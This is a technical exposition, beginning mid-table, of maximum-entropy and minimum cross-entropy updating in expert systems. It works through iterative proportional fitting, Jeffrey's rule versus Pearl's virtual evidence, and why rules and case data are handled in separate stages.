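| Set A₂ | 0.648 | 0.097 | 0.252 | 0.003 | 0.745 | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| Set A₁ | 0.783 | 0.117 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.077 |
| Set A₂ | 0.799 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.002 |
| Limit | 0.801 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.307 in all |

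After one pass of iterative proportional fitting, P(A₁ & A₂) is 0.648 and P(A₁) has fallen back to about 0.745. A second pass nearly restores P(A₁) to its required value, and with further passes P(A₁ & A₂) converges to 0.801.

The limit can also be found without any repetition. Multiply the probabilities of the two atoms in which A₁ and A₂ agree, and divide by the product of the two in which they differ. The result is the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly the propositions go together, and in the prior it is (1/9)² / (7/18)² = 4/49. Each step multiplies both A₁ atoms by one number and both ¬A₁ atoms by another, or does the same for A₂. Each of those numbers appears once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, and the odds ratio is 4/49 in every row of the table. If x is the final probability of A₁ & A₂, the new values of 0.9 force the other three atoms to be 0.9 − x, 0.9 − x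 and x − 0.8. Hence

x(x − 0.8) / (0.9 − x)² = 4/49,

a quadratic equation whose only admissible solution is x = 0.801.

Wise also tried two other pairs of new probabilities and a second prior, in which P(A₁ & A₂) is 0.389 and the odds ratio is 49/4, so the propositions tend to occur together. The table gives the updated probability of A₁ & A₂ under both priors and under independence.

| New P(A₁) | New P(A₂) | Tend to exclude each other | Independent | Tend to occur together |
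|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

The case data alone allow any value from 0.8 to 0.9 in the first row and any value from 0 to 0.1 in the other two. The prior determines where in that range the result falls. In the third row, the results from the three priors differ by a factor of 45, so the association that stage one sets between two propositions can affect the result a good deal even when the case data cover both.

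### Why the repetition reaches the right answer

It is not obvious that the limit has the least cross-entropy relative to the original prior, since each step looks back only to the step before. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved it with a geometrical argument. Let r be the current distribution and s the result of imposing one fact on it. For any distribution q that satisfies the fact, with D(q, r) standing for the cross-entropy of q relative to r,

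D(q, r) = D(q, s) + D(s, r).

This has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with cross-entropy in place of squared distance. The final answer satisfies every fact, so we can use it as q at every step. Each step therefore brings the current distribution closer to the answer by exactly the cross-entropy of that step. In Wise's example, the remaining cross-entropy falls from 1.307 to 0.939, then 0.078, then 0.002, and the amounts in the last column add up to the total.

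Csiszar traces the procedure to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan on adjusting tables of counts to known totals, and he notes gaps in two later convergence proofs. His own theorem covers any finite set of atoms and any facts that are linear in the atoms' probabilities. It also holds when the prior contains zeros, which matters here because a rule of strength 1 produces them.

The order in which the facts are imposed affects how quickly the procedure converges, but not the limit. Wen (1988), in *MCE Reasoning in Recursive Causal Networks*, gives an example in which A influences both B and C. The prior has P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.34 and P(C) = 0.31, and the data change P(B) to 0.33 and P(C) to 0.95. The exact answer is P(A) = 0.2744. One pass gives 0.2761 if it starts with C and 0.2900 if it starts with B. After two passes, both orders are within 0.0002 of the answer. At each step, Wen's program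 imposed the fact that the current distribution violated most, which usually saved a pass. When every fact is certain, one pass is enough, because later steps cannot change a probability of 0 or 1.

### What the update keeps fixed

The minimum cross-entropy answer has the form

p₁ = p₀ × (a factor for A₁ or ¬A₁) × (a factor for A₂ or ¬A₂).

The update multiplies the probabilities of any two atoms that agree on A₁ and A₂ by the same factors, so their ratio stays the same. All probabilities conditional on the values of both A₁ and A₂ are therefore unchanged, as is the odds ratio between A₁ and A₂. But P(A₂|A₁) changes, rising from 0.22 to 0.89 in Wise's first example, so a rule specifying it would no longer hold at its stated probability.

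In the stage-one example of a patient with two possible symptoms, the rules P(C|A) = 0.4 and P(C|B) = 0.7 gave a prior in which the chance of disease is 0.58 with both symptoms, 0.27 with A alone, 0.79 with B alone and 0.50 with neither. Suppose the physician is now 80% sure of A and 90% sure of B. The update leaves those four chances unchanged and assigns probabilities of 0.716 to both symptoms, 0.084 to A alone, 0.184 to B alone and 0.016 to neither. The patient's chance of disease is the average of the four chances weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.59.

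Atoms with zero prior probability also stay at zero, since no factor in the product can turn zero into a positive number. Csiszar shows that the update adds no new zeros if some distribution satisfies the facts and gives positive probability to every atom that has positive prior probability.

Case data can conflict with the prior's zeros. Under a rule of strength 1 that everyone with the symptoms has the disease, the atom A & ¬C has probability zero. Suppose the data then give P(A) = 0.8 and P(C) = 0.6. Each value is possible on its own, but together they would require more patients with the symptoms than with the disease. Iterative proportional fitting ends up alternating between a distribution in which A and C both have probability 0.8 and one in which both have 0.6. A program should check for this alternation, since stopping after a set number of passes would return one of the two distributions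 as if it were the answer.

### Reports that arrive one after another

In Wise's example, one pass of Jeffrey's rule, updating A₁ first, ended with P(A₁) = 0.745 and P(A₂) = 0.9. The opposite order would end with P(A₁) = 0.9 and P(A₂) = 0.745. If a program treats each report as a separate update and then discards it, the answer depends on which report came last. If two reports about the same symptom put P(A) at 0.8 and 0.6, the later one completely replaces the earlier one.

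Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, attribute the effect to uncertain evidence, which they say has meaning only relative to what the person currently believes. "The probability of A₁ is now 0.9" describes a belief at one moment, and that belief may reasonably change when news about A₂ arrives. If A₁ and A₂ tend to exclude each other, evidence for A₂ is evidence against A₁, so one should expect the fall to 0.745 if the 0.9 did not already take that evidence into account.

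If instead both reports are meant to hold at the end, the program has to keep the first while it imposes the second. Csiszar's geometry implies that updating on the first fact, and then on both together, gives the same distribution as updating the original prior on both at once, so the order of the reports doesn't matter. Wise and Henrion's p₁ doesn't depend on order because it is defined by updating p₀ on all the case data at once.

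The order of updating does not matter for facts known with certainty, because conditioning on A₁ and then on A₂ gives the same result as conditioning on A₁ & A₂. It also does not matter if the prior treats A₁ and A₂ as independent, because changing the probability of one does not change the probability of the other. In all other cases, someone must decide whether a new report adds to an earlier one or replaces it, which cannot be determined from the reported probabilities alone. For example, a second physician's 0.6 may be a better-informed revision of the first physician's 0.8, or a separate opinion that should be combined with it.

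### Two meanings of "90% sure"

When case data are uncertain, "I am 90% sure" may describe either the speaker's final belief after considering everything or only the strength of a new piece of evidence. In the second case, it means that a report is, for example, nine times as likely to arrive if the symptom is present as if it is absent, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of nine. Applying minimum cross-entropy updating directly gives the wrong answer in this second case.

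Jeffrey's rule takes the first kind of input. Virtual evidence, a method introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, takes the second. It multiplies each atom's probability by the probability of the report given that atom, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) attribute the difference between the two methods to how one specifies the evidence. Jeffrey's input depends on both the evidence and earlier beliefs, while Pearl's depends only on the evidence.

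*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) shows how much this can matter. A disease affects 1% of people. A test for it is positive in 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who do not, so about 6% of all tests are positive. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain it is positive.

| Reading of "80%" | P(test positive) afterwards | P(disease) afterwards | Likelihood ratio of the glimpse |
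|---|---|---|---|
| New probability (Jeffrey) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 64 |
| Strength of evidence (Pearl) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 4 |

On Pearl's reading, the glimpse favours a positive result by only 4 to 1. Positive results are rare, so a negative result is still more likely. To justify an 80% belief in a positive result, the glimpse would have to favour it by about 64 to 1.

The last column translates between the two methods. Both leave the probabilities conditional on the test result unchanged, so any update by one has a counterpart in the other. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) credits Chan and Darwiche with this result and gives a recent example of how easily people confuse the two. In one type of artificial neuron, a formula presented as an approximation of one update is exactly the other update.

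How much the two methods disagree depends on the prior. Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025), in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, work through an example of a test that comes out positive 58% of the time and whose result is read with 75% certainty. The two methods give the illness probabilities of 5/13 (0.385) and 13/35 (0.371). When a proposition starts with a probability of exactly 0.5, evidence that favours it by 9 to 1 raises that probability to 0.9, so the two methods agree.

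With several reports, the two readings can give different results even when the propositions start at 0.5, as both do in Wise's first example. If we read each "0.9" as a likelihood ratio of 9, we multiply the four atoms by 81, 9, 9 and 1 and rescale. P(A₁) and P(A₂) then end at 0.776 instead of 0.9, and P(A₁ & A₂) at 0.559 instead of 0.801. Either report alone would raise its own proposition to 0.9, but the two propositions are negatively correlated under the prior, so each report also lowers the probability of the other proposition. To bring both to 0.9, the reports would each need a likelihood ratio of about 28.

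Researchers have not agreed on when to use each reading. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) finds that most researchers who compared them were reluctant to choose. Jacobs suggests Jeffrey's rule for correcting a belief and Pearl's for improving one, but admits that this is vague. He also observes that Jeffrey's rule changes nothing when the new probability equals the old one, while Pearl's changes nothing when the evidence favours neither side. This gives a more practical test, which is to ask what the speaker would mean by "fifty-fifty" about a rare symptom. The numbers are evidence strengths if it means that the examination was useless, and new probabilities if it means that the symptom is now as likely as not.

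Medical software often needs to treat a patient's uncertain answer as evidence to combine with the prior probability. *MoBayes* (2026), a system that questions patients in conversation, gives the answer "I think so" a confidence of 0.5. Its formula then treats that answer as twice as likely from a patient who has the symptom as from one who does not. If 10% of patients have a fever, "I think so" raises the probability of fever to 18%. Entering 0.5 as the new probability would raise it to 50%.

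The two-stage procedure can also handle such reports by adding a proposition for "this report arrived", giving it the stated probabilities under A and ¬A, and conditioning on it as a certain fact. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) describes the same method for Bayesian networks, where the report becomes an extra node. The order in which several such reports arrive does not affect the result, because Pearl's updates commute. Attaching the report to p₀ after stage one is safer than entering its probabilities as rules, because a rule can change the probability of its own condition. If nothing else is known about A, entering P(report|A) = 0.9 and P(report|¬A) = 0.5 as rules would lower P(A) from 0.5 to 0.41 before any report had arrived.

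New probabilities are preferable, however, when the physician can honestly supply them, because they replace the prior probability of the symptom, while a likelihood ratio has to be combined with it. The prior from stage one may depend on an arbitrary choice of vocabulary. With the rule P(C|A) = 0.9, splitting the patients without symptoms into two categories lowered P(A) from 0.41 to 0.26. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 then raises P(A) to 0.86 in the first vocabulary and 0.76 in the second, but a new probability of 0.9 gives the same result in both. To supply that probability, the physician has to do the weighing that the program was supposed to do.

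If the fact is certain, Pearl's and Jeffrey's updates agree, so there is no need to choose between them. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) prove this in a very general setting in *Partial Markov Categories*.

### A theorem about a different divergence

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved that Jeffrey's rule decreases the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed results to the model's predictions, and Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, gave a shorter proof. This result resembles the derivation at the start of stage two, but that derivation uses the divergence from the new joint distribution to the old one.

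Jacobs's disease test illustrates the difference. Suppose that 80% of a large batch of tests are positive and that the test's accuracy is fixed. One application of Jeffrey's rule raises the estimated share of people with the disease from 1% to 12%. This raises the predicted share of positive tests from 6% to 15%. That is still far from 80%, but the divergence falls from 1.78 to 1.03. Repeating the update lowers the divergence further and moves the estimated share of people with the disease towards 88%, at which 80% of tests would be positive. Pinzón and Palamidessi identify each repetition as a step of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model to data.

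In stage two, the update is applied only once, because the new probability then holds and a second application would change nothing. The update keeps the chance of disease given each test result fixed, but not the accuracy of the test. For a single patient whose test is positive with probability 0.8, the chance of disease given a positive result therefore stays at 12%.

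## Why rules and case data are handled separately

Rules and case data both constrain probabilities, but pooling them and maximising entropy once can fail, as an example from Wise and Henrion shows. One rule sets the probability of pregnancy at 40% for a patient with a swollen belly and morning sickness, and another sets it at zero for a male patient. The patient is a man with both symptoms. The two-stage procedure, which builds a prior from the rules and then updates it on the case data, gives him a zero probability of pregnancy. The one-stage procedure gives no answer because no distribution satisfies both rules and both facts.

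### The pregnancy example in two stages

Let S be the two symptoms together, M male and G pregnant, so that the rules are P(G|S) = 0.4 and P(G|M) = 0. The second rule gives zero probability to the two atoms in which M and G are both true. Of the six that remain, three contain S. The first rule gives 40% of their total probability to the atom with G, and maximum entropy splits the other 60% equally between the two without G. In the prior, 30% of patients with the symptoms are therefore male, although the expert did not supply that figure.

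The table gives the prior and three updates.

| Atom | Prior | S certain | S certain, P(M) = 0.5 | S and M certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S & M & ¬G | 0.149 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1 |
| S & ¬M & G | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0 |
| S & ¬M & ¬G | 0.149 | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0 |
| ¬S & M & ¬G | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬S & ¬M & G | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬S & ¬M & ¬G | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(G) | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0 |

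In the prior, P(S) is 0.498 and P(M) is 0.317. Once we learn S, the chance of pregnancy is 0.4, as the rule requires. If we also learn M, it drops to 0. Wise and Henrion call this a simple example of non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. They explain that the 40% rule was based on a significant chance that the patient was female. That chance is 70% in the prior, and the case data replace it.

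With P(M) = 0.5, Jeffrey's rule changes the proportions of men and women but keeps the chance of pregnancy for a woman with the symptoms at 0.4/0.7, or 0.571. The updated probability of pregnancy is half of that, 0.286.

The figure of 0.571 for a woman is only as accurate as the estimate that 30% of patients with these symptoms are men. The rules allow that proportion to be anywhere from 0 to 60%, which puts a woman's chance of pregnancy anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Few men have morning sickness, so the true figure is probably close to 0.4. The two-stage procedure gives the right probability for a man whatever the proportion, but the expert must supply the proportion for it to give the right probability for a woman.

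### What happens in one stage

If a program maximises entropy subject to the rules and the data together, P(G|S) = 0.4 must hold for this patient. When S is certain, P(G) therefore stays at 0.4, however likely the patient is to be a man.

| P(M) | Two-stage P(G) | One-stage P(G) | Two-stage P(G given ¬M) | One-stage P(G given ¬M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
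| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.229 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.114 | no solution | 0.571 | no solution |
| 1 | 0 | no solution | – | no solution |

The last column shows how the one-stage procedure keeps P(G) at 0.4. As the patient becomes more likely to be a man, the procedure has to make pregnancy more likely for a woman. At P(M) = 0.6, every woman with the symptoms is pregnant, and above 0.6 the constraints have no solution.

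The failure is harder to notice if the only fact is that the patient is a man. G is then impossible, so the equation for P(G|S) = 0.4 can hold only if P(S) is zero. The program reports no conflict and assigns zero probability to a man having a swollen belly and morning sickness. The two-stage procedure assigns 47%, which is too high but does not rule the symptoms out.

Base rates cause the same problem even when the patient is not unusual. If a patient certainly has the symptom, the physician's rule P(C|A) = 0.4 requires P(C) to be 0.4, but a 5% base rate for the disease requires it to be 0.05. Wise and Henrion's reactor example included a base rate that set the probability of no accident at 1%, on the grounds that operators would consult the program only after an alarm. If the rules and case data were applied together in one stage, that probability would have to stay at 1% even if every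 alarm proved false.

### When the two procedures agree

The two procedures give the same answer exactly when the second stage leaves every rule true. The proof is short if we start from the product form of the prior. Taking logarithms of that form gives

log p₀ = −log Z + Σ_j β_j f_j,

where f_j is an atom's score under rule j. Now let q be any distribution that satisfies the rules. The average of each f_j under q is zero, so the average of log p₀ under q is just −log Z. Hence

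Σ q log(q/p₀) = Σ q log q − Σ q log p₀ = log Z − H(q).

So among the distributions that satisfy the rules, the one with the least cross-entropy relative to p₀ is also the one with the greatest entropy. (If some rules have strength 0 or 1, the sums run over the atoms that those rules allow.)

It follows that updating p₀ on the data while imposing the rules again gives the one-stage answer. The ordinary second stage minimises the same cross-entropy over a larger set, the distributions that satisfy the data but not necessarily the rules. If the minimiser over the larger set satisfies the rules, it is also the minimiser over the smaller set, and the two procedures agree. If it violates a rule, the procedures disagree, because the one-stage answer satisfies every rule.

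When S is certain and P(M) = 0.5, the two-stage answer has a cross-entropy of 0.785 relative to the prior, and the one-stage answer has 0.844. The one-stage answer is higher by 0.058 (calculated from the unrounded values) because it keeps P(G|S) at 0.4. When S is certain and nothing is known about M, both rules still hold after the update, so the two answers are the same.

In *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics*, Kern-Isberner and Spohn (2024) call the first result Coherence and trace it to Shore and Johnson's work on cross-entropy. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, treat it as a check on the method's consistency. Kern-Isberner and Spohn also show that when a fact is certain, reversing the stages, by conditioning the uniform distribution on the fact and then imposing the rules, gives the one-stage answer. For a woman with the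 symptoms, imposing the rules first gives 0.571 and conditioning on the facts first gives 0.4. When facts are uncertain, reversing the stages no longer gives the one-stage answer, because imposing the rules afterwards can change the probabilities that the data had set.

### Rules that mention every proposition

Wise and Henrion remarked that the difference would disappear if every rule were conditioned on every possible proposition instead of just one or two. Such rules would contain no hidden assumption about the patient's sex, so a program could find p₁ in either one step or two.

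We can test this by replacing the two rules with four, one for each combination of S and M. The probability of pregnancy is 0 in both combinations with M, 0.571 for a woman with the symptoms and 0.5 for a woman without them. Data about S and M move probability between combinations but don't change the probability of pregnancy within any of them. All four rules therefore still hold, and by the agreement result the one-stage and two-stage answers are equal.

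Full conditioning removes the difference between the one-stage and two-stage procedures only when the data concern the conditions of the rules, not their conclusion. Suppose a woman with the symptoms takes a test that leaves her physician 90% sure that she is pregnant. The two-stage procedure sets the probability of pregnancy to 0.9. The one-stage procedure has no solution, because it must also satisfy the rule that puts this probability at 0.571.

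It doesn't remove assumptions from the prior either. The four rules don't specify what share of patients with the symptoms are male, and maximum entropy now sets it at 34% instead of 30%. If we know only a patient's symptoms, the resulting probability of pregnancy is 0.38.

Wise and Henrion conceded that experts might find fully conditioned rules much harder to supply. In their reactor example, ten propositions described the alarms and symptoms, so each conclusion would have needed 1,024 rules.

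### Both stages as updates

Hunter, in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, divides any theory of uncertain reasoning into a static part, about whether a person's beliefs are consistent at one moment, and a dynamic part, about how they should change. This distinction gives a reason to doubt that the two stages can be justified just by saying that the first creates a prior and the second changes it. Someone who believes a die is fair should give "one or two" a probability of 1/3, which is a static matter. If she then learns that the average score is 4.5, many consistent sets of probabilities fit that average, and choosing between them is a dynamic matter. Minimising cross-entropy relative to the fair die lowers the probability of "one or two" to 0.13.

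Hunter assigns the static part to probability theory and the dynamic part to entropy. MYCIN's rules for combining certainty factors are mostly static, so he regards them as alternatives to probability theory, not to maximum entropy. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising cross-entropy relative to a uniform distribution, so he counts it as an update too. The uniform starting distribution has to be assumed, because the method does not supply it.

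On this view, the procedure is a chain of two updates, from the uniform distribution to p₀ and from p₀ to p₁, and the second update can break the constraints imposed by the first. The reason for allowing this has to come from what the rules are about, not from calling p₀ a prior.

### Summaries of a population and laws

Giffin and Caticha describe a factory that makes loaded dice, no two alike. On average, face 2 comes up twice as often as face 5. A customer who buys one die and throws it repeatedly should update in sequence, first on the factory's average and then on the throws. The average is a sensible place to start, but it need not hold for this die, and its influence should fade as the throws accumulate. An engineer who throws dice drawn at random from the whole output to learn about the factory should impose the average and the data together as constraints, because the average describes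 the factory and so has to hold after the data as well as before.

Giffin and Caticha hold that sequential updating is right when new information makes an old constraint obsolete, and simultaneous updating is right when the old constraint remains valid. "Obsolete" is a little strong for a medical rule, because the 40% figure remains true of patients with the symptoms even though it doesn't apply to a man who has them. The program should therefore keep p₀ for the next patient and discard only p₁.

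Didier Dubois and Henri Prade drew a related distinction between focusing and revision, which Smets (1993) explains with a die example in *Jeffrey's Rule of Conditioning Generalized to Belief Functions*. A person revises her probability of a six when a reliable witness tells her that the die has landed on an even number. She focuses when she considers only the even outcomes without having learned anything. Smets observes that the distinction is more conceptual than practical in ordinary probability theory, because conditioning handles both.

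Kern-Isberner and Spohn argue that the distinction matters in practice once rules are involved. They separate generic beliefs, which carry over from one situation to the next, from contextual ones. Focusing applies generic beliefs to a particular case, and they do this by conditioning. When new information is on the same level as the old, they update on both together.

The sentence "the patient is a woman" can be treated as case data or as a rule, and the two treatments give different answers from the same three numbers. If the sentence describes one person from a mixed population, it is case data, and her chance of pregnancy given the symptoms is 0.571. If the physician has discovered that the clinic admits only women and that the 40% figure came from its records, the sentence is a fact about the population, and the one-stage answer of 0.4 is correct.

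Dubois and Prade blamed the confusion between focusing and revision on using a single distribution, and preferred upper and lower probabilities. For the woman from a mixed population, these would be 1 and 0.4. Kern-Isberner and Spohn reply that a single distribution is enough if one keeps track of which level each statement belongs to. They seem right about the confusion, but the range also shows how little can be inferred about her from the rules.

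Kern-Isberner and Spohn's main example in favour of combining all the information is a murder. Big Boss has hired one of three killers, Peter, Paul or Mary, after tossing a coin to decide between a man and a woman. The maximum-entropy distribution gives Mary a probability of 0.5 and each man 0.25. The police then learn that Peter was under arrest at the time. Conditioning on this alibi raises Mary's probability to 2/3, which Kern-Isberner and Spohn find unintuitive. Imposing the coin's probability and the alibi together gives Mary and Paul 0.5 each, which they consider correct because both pieces of information concern the same crime.

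Their verdict depends on a detail that the story leaves out. If Big Boss would have sent Paul in Peter's place, the probability depends only on the coin, and 0.5 is right. But Big Boss may have already picked one of the men at random, independently of the arrest. In that case, there would have been no murder if the choice had been Peter, so the murder is evidence that the coin did not select a man, and 2/3 is right. One statement may be evidence about another even when both concern the same event.

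The philosopher Jon Williamson defends the one-stage view as a general principle. In Williamson's *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023), beliefs must satisfy all the constraints that the evidence imposes and otherwise be as noncommittal as possible. When the evidence changes, they are recalculated from scratch. Williamson's *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* (2009) discusses Teddy Seidenfeld's example of a die with an expected score of 3.5, where we learn that a throw was even. Conditioning gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each, which raises the average to 4. Keeping the average at 3.5 requires probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22 respectively. Williamson answers that conditioning is wrong to violate the 3.5 average if it constrains beliefs about this throw, and that otherwise the average should be dropped as a constraint.

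Williamson's position also avoids the pregnant man problem. He lets a frequency constrain a belief about an individual only if the evidence gives no frequency for a narrower class to which the individual belongs. Since the frequency is zero for all men, it is also zero for men with the symptoms, and this narrower frequency is used instead of the 40%. This is a reasonable repair, but someone has to decide which rules apply to a case before maximising entropy. The two-stage procedure needs a similar judgement about which rules to protect, because it lets the data override them by default.

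Some rules do hold in every case. One example is that men do not become pregnant. Stage two preserves this rule automatically because an atom with zero probability stays at zero. A rule of intermediate strength can also be a law. For example, the child of a parent with one copy of a gene variant inherits it with probability 0.5, whatever else is true of the family. Such a law amounts to a large set of fully conditioned rules of equal strength, so data about the conditions cannot change it.

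Under the maximum-entropy prior, a rule often behaves this way by default. By the graph theorem, data about A and B leave P(C|A) unchanged if no chain of rules connects B to C except through A. In the pregnancy example, a separate rule links M to G, so data about M can override P(G|S). A rule thus acts as a law unless another rule creates an exception. This default is sensible, but it depends on the expert having written down every relevant connection.

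Case data about a rule's conclusion can change the rule's conditional probability, even when the rule is a law. In Jacobs's example of a test result read in the dark, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of a positive result given the disease from 0.9 to 0.998. The probability rises because we now have evidence about how the test came out, not because the test has become more accurate.

### A new rule learned midway

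A physician may learn a new general rule while a case is still open. In *Three Scenarios for the Revision of Epistemic States*, Dubois (2008) distinguishes this from applying rules to the facts of a case and from merging several pieces of uncertain evidence. He argues that repeated revision makes no sense when applying rules to a case, because the facts only determine which conclusions the rules support. Adding rules changes the background knowledge and can sensibly happen many times.

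Suppose the patient is a woman with the symptoms, so her chance of pregnancy is 0.571, and the physician reads that only 10% of patients with these symptoms are men. A program cannot enter P(M|S) = 0.1 as case data, because this patient is already recorded as a woman. It must add the statement to the rules, recompute p₀ and apply the case data again, which lowers her chance of pregnancy to 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. Kern-Isberner and Spohn prescribe these steps whenever the new rule is compatible with the old ones. The program can follow them only if it has stored the rules and the case data separately, since p₁ alone contains no record of which constraints produced it.

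If the new rule contradicts an old one, they update p₀ on the new rule and then reapply the facts. Suppose a better study raises P(G|S) from 0.4 to 0.6. Updating the old prior on the new figure gives P(S) = 0.477, whereas deleting the old rule and starting again gives 0.463. The results differ because the old rule still influences the updated prior, an effect that Giffin and Caticha also mention. This is harmless for a woman with the symptoms, since both methods give 0.75. But if the old figure was a mistake, there is no reason to let it influence the result, and deleting the old rule is cleaner.

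Neither kind of update can reverse a rule of strength 1. Kern-Isberner and Rödder (2003), in *Belief Revision and Information Fusion in a Probabilistic Environment*, avoid this limit by attaching each old rule to an extra proposition that represents the lesson in which the person learned it. In their example, a child named Grete first learns that all birds fly and later learns about penguins and ostriches. The user has to choose a weight for the early lesson. With a weight of 0.9, Grete's probability that a bird flies falls from 1 to 0.85, and she can recover the old belief by conditioning on the early lesson.

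A rule and a piece of case data can have the same form. *Entropy-Driven Inference and Inconsistency* (Rödder and Xu, 1999) describes a population in which 40% of men and 10% of women smoke, with further rules that link smoking, sex and alcohol. Suppose we guess from a young man's age that he is 95% likely to smoke if he drinks. As case data, this conditional raises his chance of smoking from 0.40 to 0.64. As a rule about the population, it would be compatible with the other rules, but his chance would stay at 0.40 because the rule for men already fixes it. A program that accepts conditionals therefore needs the user to specify whether each one describes the population or the person.

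## How the two distributions are computed

The same loop computes both distributions. It imposes one constraint at a time, changing the distribution as little as possible as measured by cross-entropy, and cycles through the constraints until they all hold at once. It starts from the uniform distribution and imposes the rules to find p₀, then starts from p₀ and imposes the case data to find p₁. When the constraints are new probabilities for propositions, this loop is iterative proportional fitting, so only the step for imposing a rule remains to be specified.

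### One rule at a time

Let q be the current distribution and P(C|A) = p the rule to impose. The step first computes

t = p × q(A & ¬C) / ((1 − p) × q(A & C)).

The step then multiplies every atom in A & ¬C by t^(−p) and every atom in A & C by t^(1−p), and leaves the atoms outside A unchanged. It then rescales all the atoms to sum to 1. The ratio of the second factor to the first is t, the value needed to bring the odds of C given A to p/(1 − p). If the rule already holds, t is 1 and the distribution doesn't change. If p is 1, the step sets the atoms in A & ¬C to zero. If A is always true, the step is Jeffrey's rule.

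In the example of the patient with two possible symptoms, the rules are P(C|A) = 0.4 and P(C|B) = 0.7. The uniform distribution gives each of the eight atoms probability 0.125, so t for the first rule is (0.4 × 0.25)/(0.6 × 0.25) = 0.667. The step multiplies the atoms in A & C by 0.667^0.6, or 0.784, and those in A & ¬C by 0.667^(−0.4), or 1.176. The eight probabilities now sum to 0.990. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.099 for each atom in A & C, 0.148 for each in A & ¬C, and 0.126 for each of the other four.

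P(C|B) is 0.45 at this point, so the second rule requires t = 2.85. Imposing this rule raises P(C|A) to 0.516, so the first rule has to be imposed again.

| Passes completed | P(C given A) | P(C given B) | P(C given A & B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.700 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.700 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.404 | 0.700 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.58 |

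Csiszár explained why the loop converges. Each rule is a linear equation, so each step reduces the cross-entropy of p₀ relative to the current distribution by exactly the cross-entropy of that step. The total to be removed is finite, so the steps must shrink towards zero, and a step can be that small only if the current distribution already nearly satisfies its equation. In the example, the cross-entropy of p₀ relative to the uniform distribution is 0.087. The first pass removes 0.071 of this, and two passes remove more than 99%.

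Convergence can mislead if two experts enter strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 for the same rule. As in stage one, both can hold only if P(A) is zero. The loop then switches P(C|A) between the two values forever, and each pass cuts the odds of A by about 8%. After about 80 passes, P(A) is below 0.001. A program that tests the linear equations will find errors close to zero and stop, whereas one that tests the conditional probabilities will never stop. Rödder and Xu call this conditional inconsistency and regard it as harmless, since in logic anything follows from a contradictory premise. But it matters to a physician whose next patient has the symptoms, so a program should test the conditional probabilities and limit the number of passes.

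### Solving for the multipliers

The alternative is to search for the multipliers β_j in the product form of p₀. They are the values that minimise

log Z(β) = log Σ exp(Σ_j β_j f_j),

where the outer sum runs over the atoms and f_j is an atom's score under rule j. The slope of this function in the direction of β_j is the average of f_j under the current distribution, which works out as P(A & C) − p × P(A). It is zero exactly when the linear equation for the rule holds. The function is also convex, so a point where every slope is zero is a global minimum. For the two symptoms, the minimum lies at β = −0.98 for the first rule and 1.31 for the second.

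Minimizing log Z over β is the dual of the original problem. The minimum equals the greatest entropy, 1.99 in the example, and at every other β log Z is greater than the entropy of any distribution that satisfies the rules. Entropy is never negative, so if log Z is below zero at any β, the rules contradict each other.

Goldman describes a version in which Agmon, Alhassid and Levine minimised the function with a modified Newton–Raphson procedure, which uses the function's curvature as well as its slopes. Wen used the Fletcher–Reeves method, which needs only the slopes. The rule-by-rule loop minimises the same function, because each step adds log t to one multiplier and so moves it to its best value given the others. The choice of method therefore depends on speed and convenience. Newton's method needs fewer rounds, but each round requires computing how every pair of rules interacts.

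*MESA* instead represents the distribution by an artificial sample of cases, which simulated annealing adjusts until it fits. With n cases, every probability is a multiple of 1/n, so greater precision requires a larger sample.

### Why large rule sets are hard

All the exact methods sum over atoms. This is no longer much of a problem for Wise and Henrion's reactor example, because its 262,144 atoms take up about two megabytes and an ordinary computer can run through them in a moment. But thirty propositions give about a billion atoms, and fifty give about 10^15.

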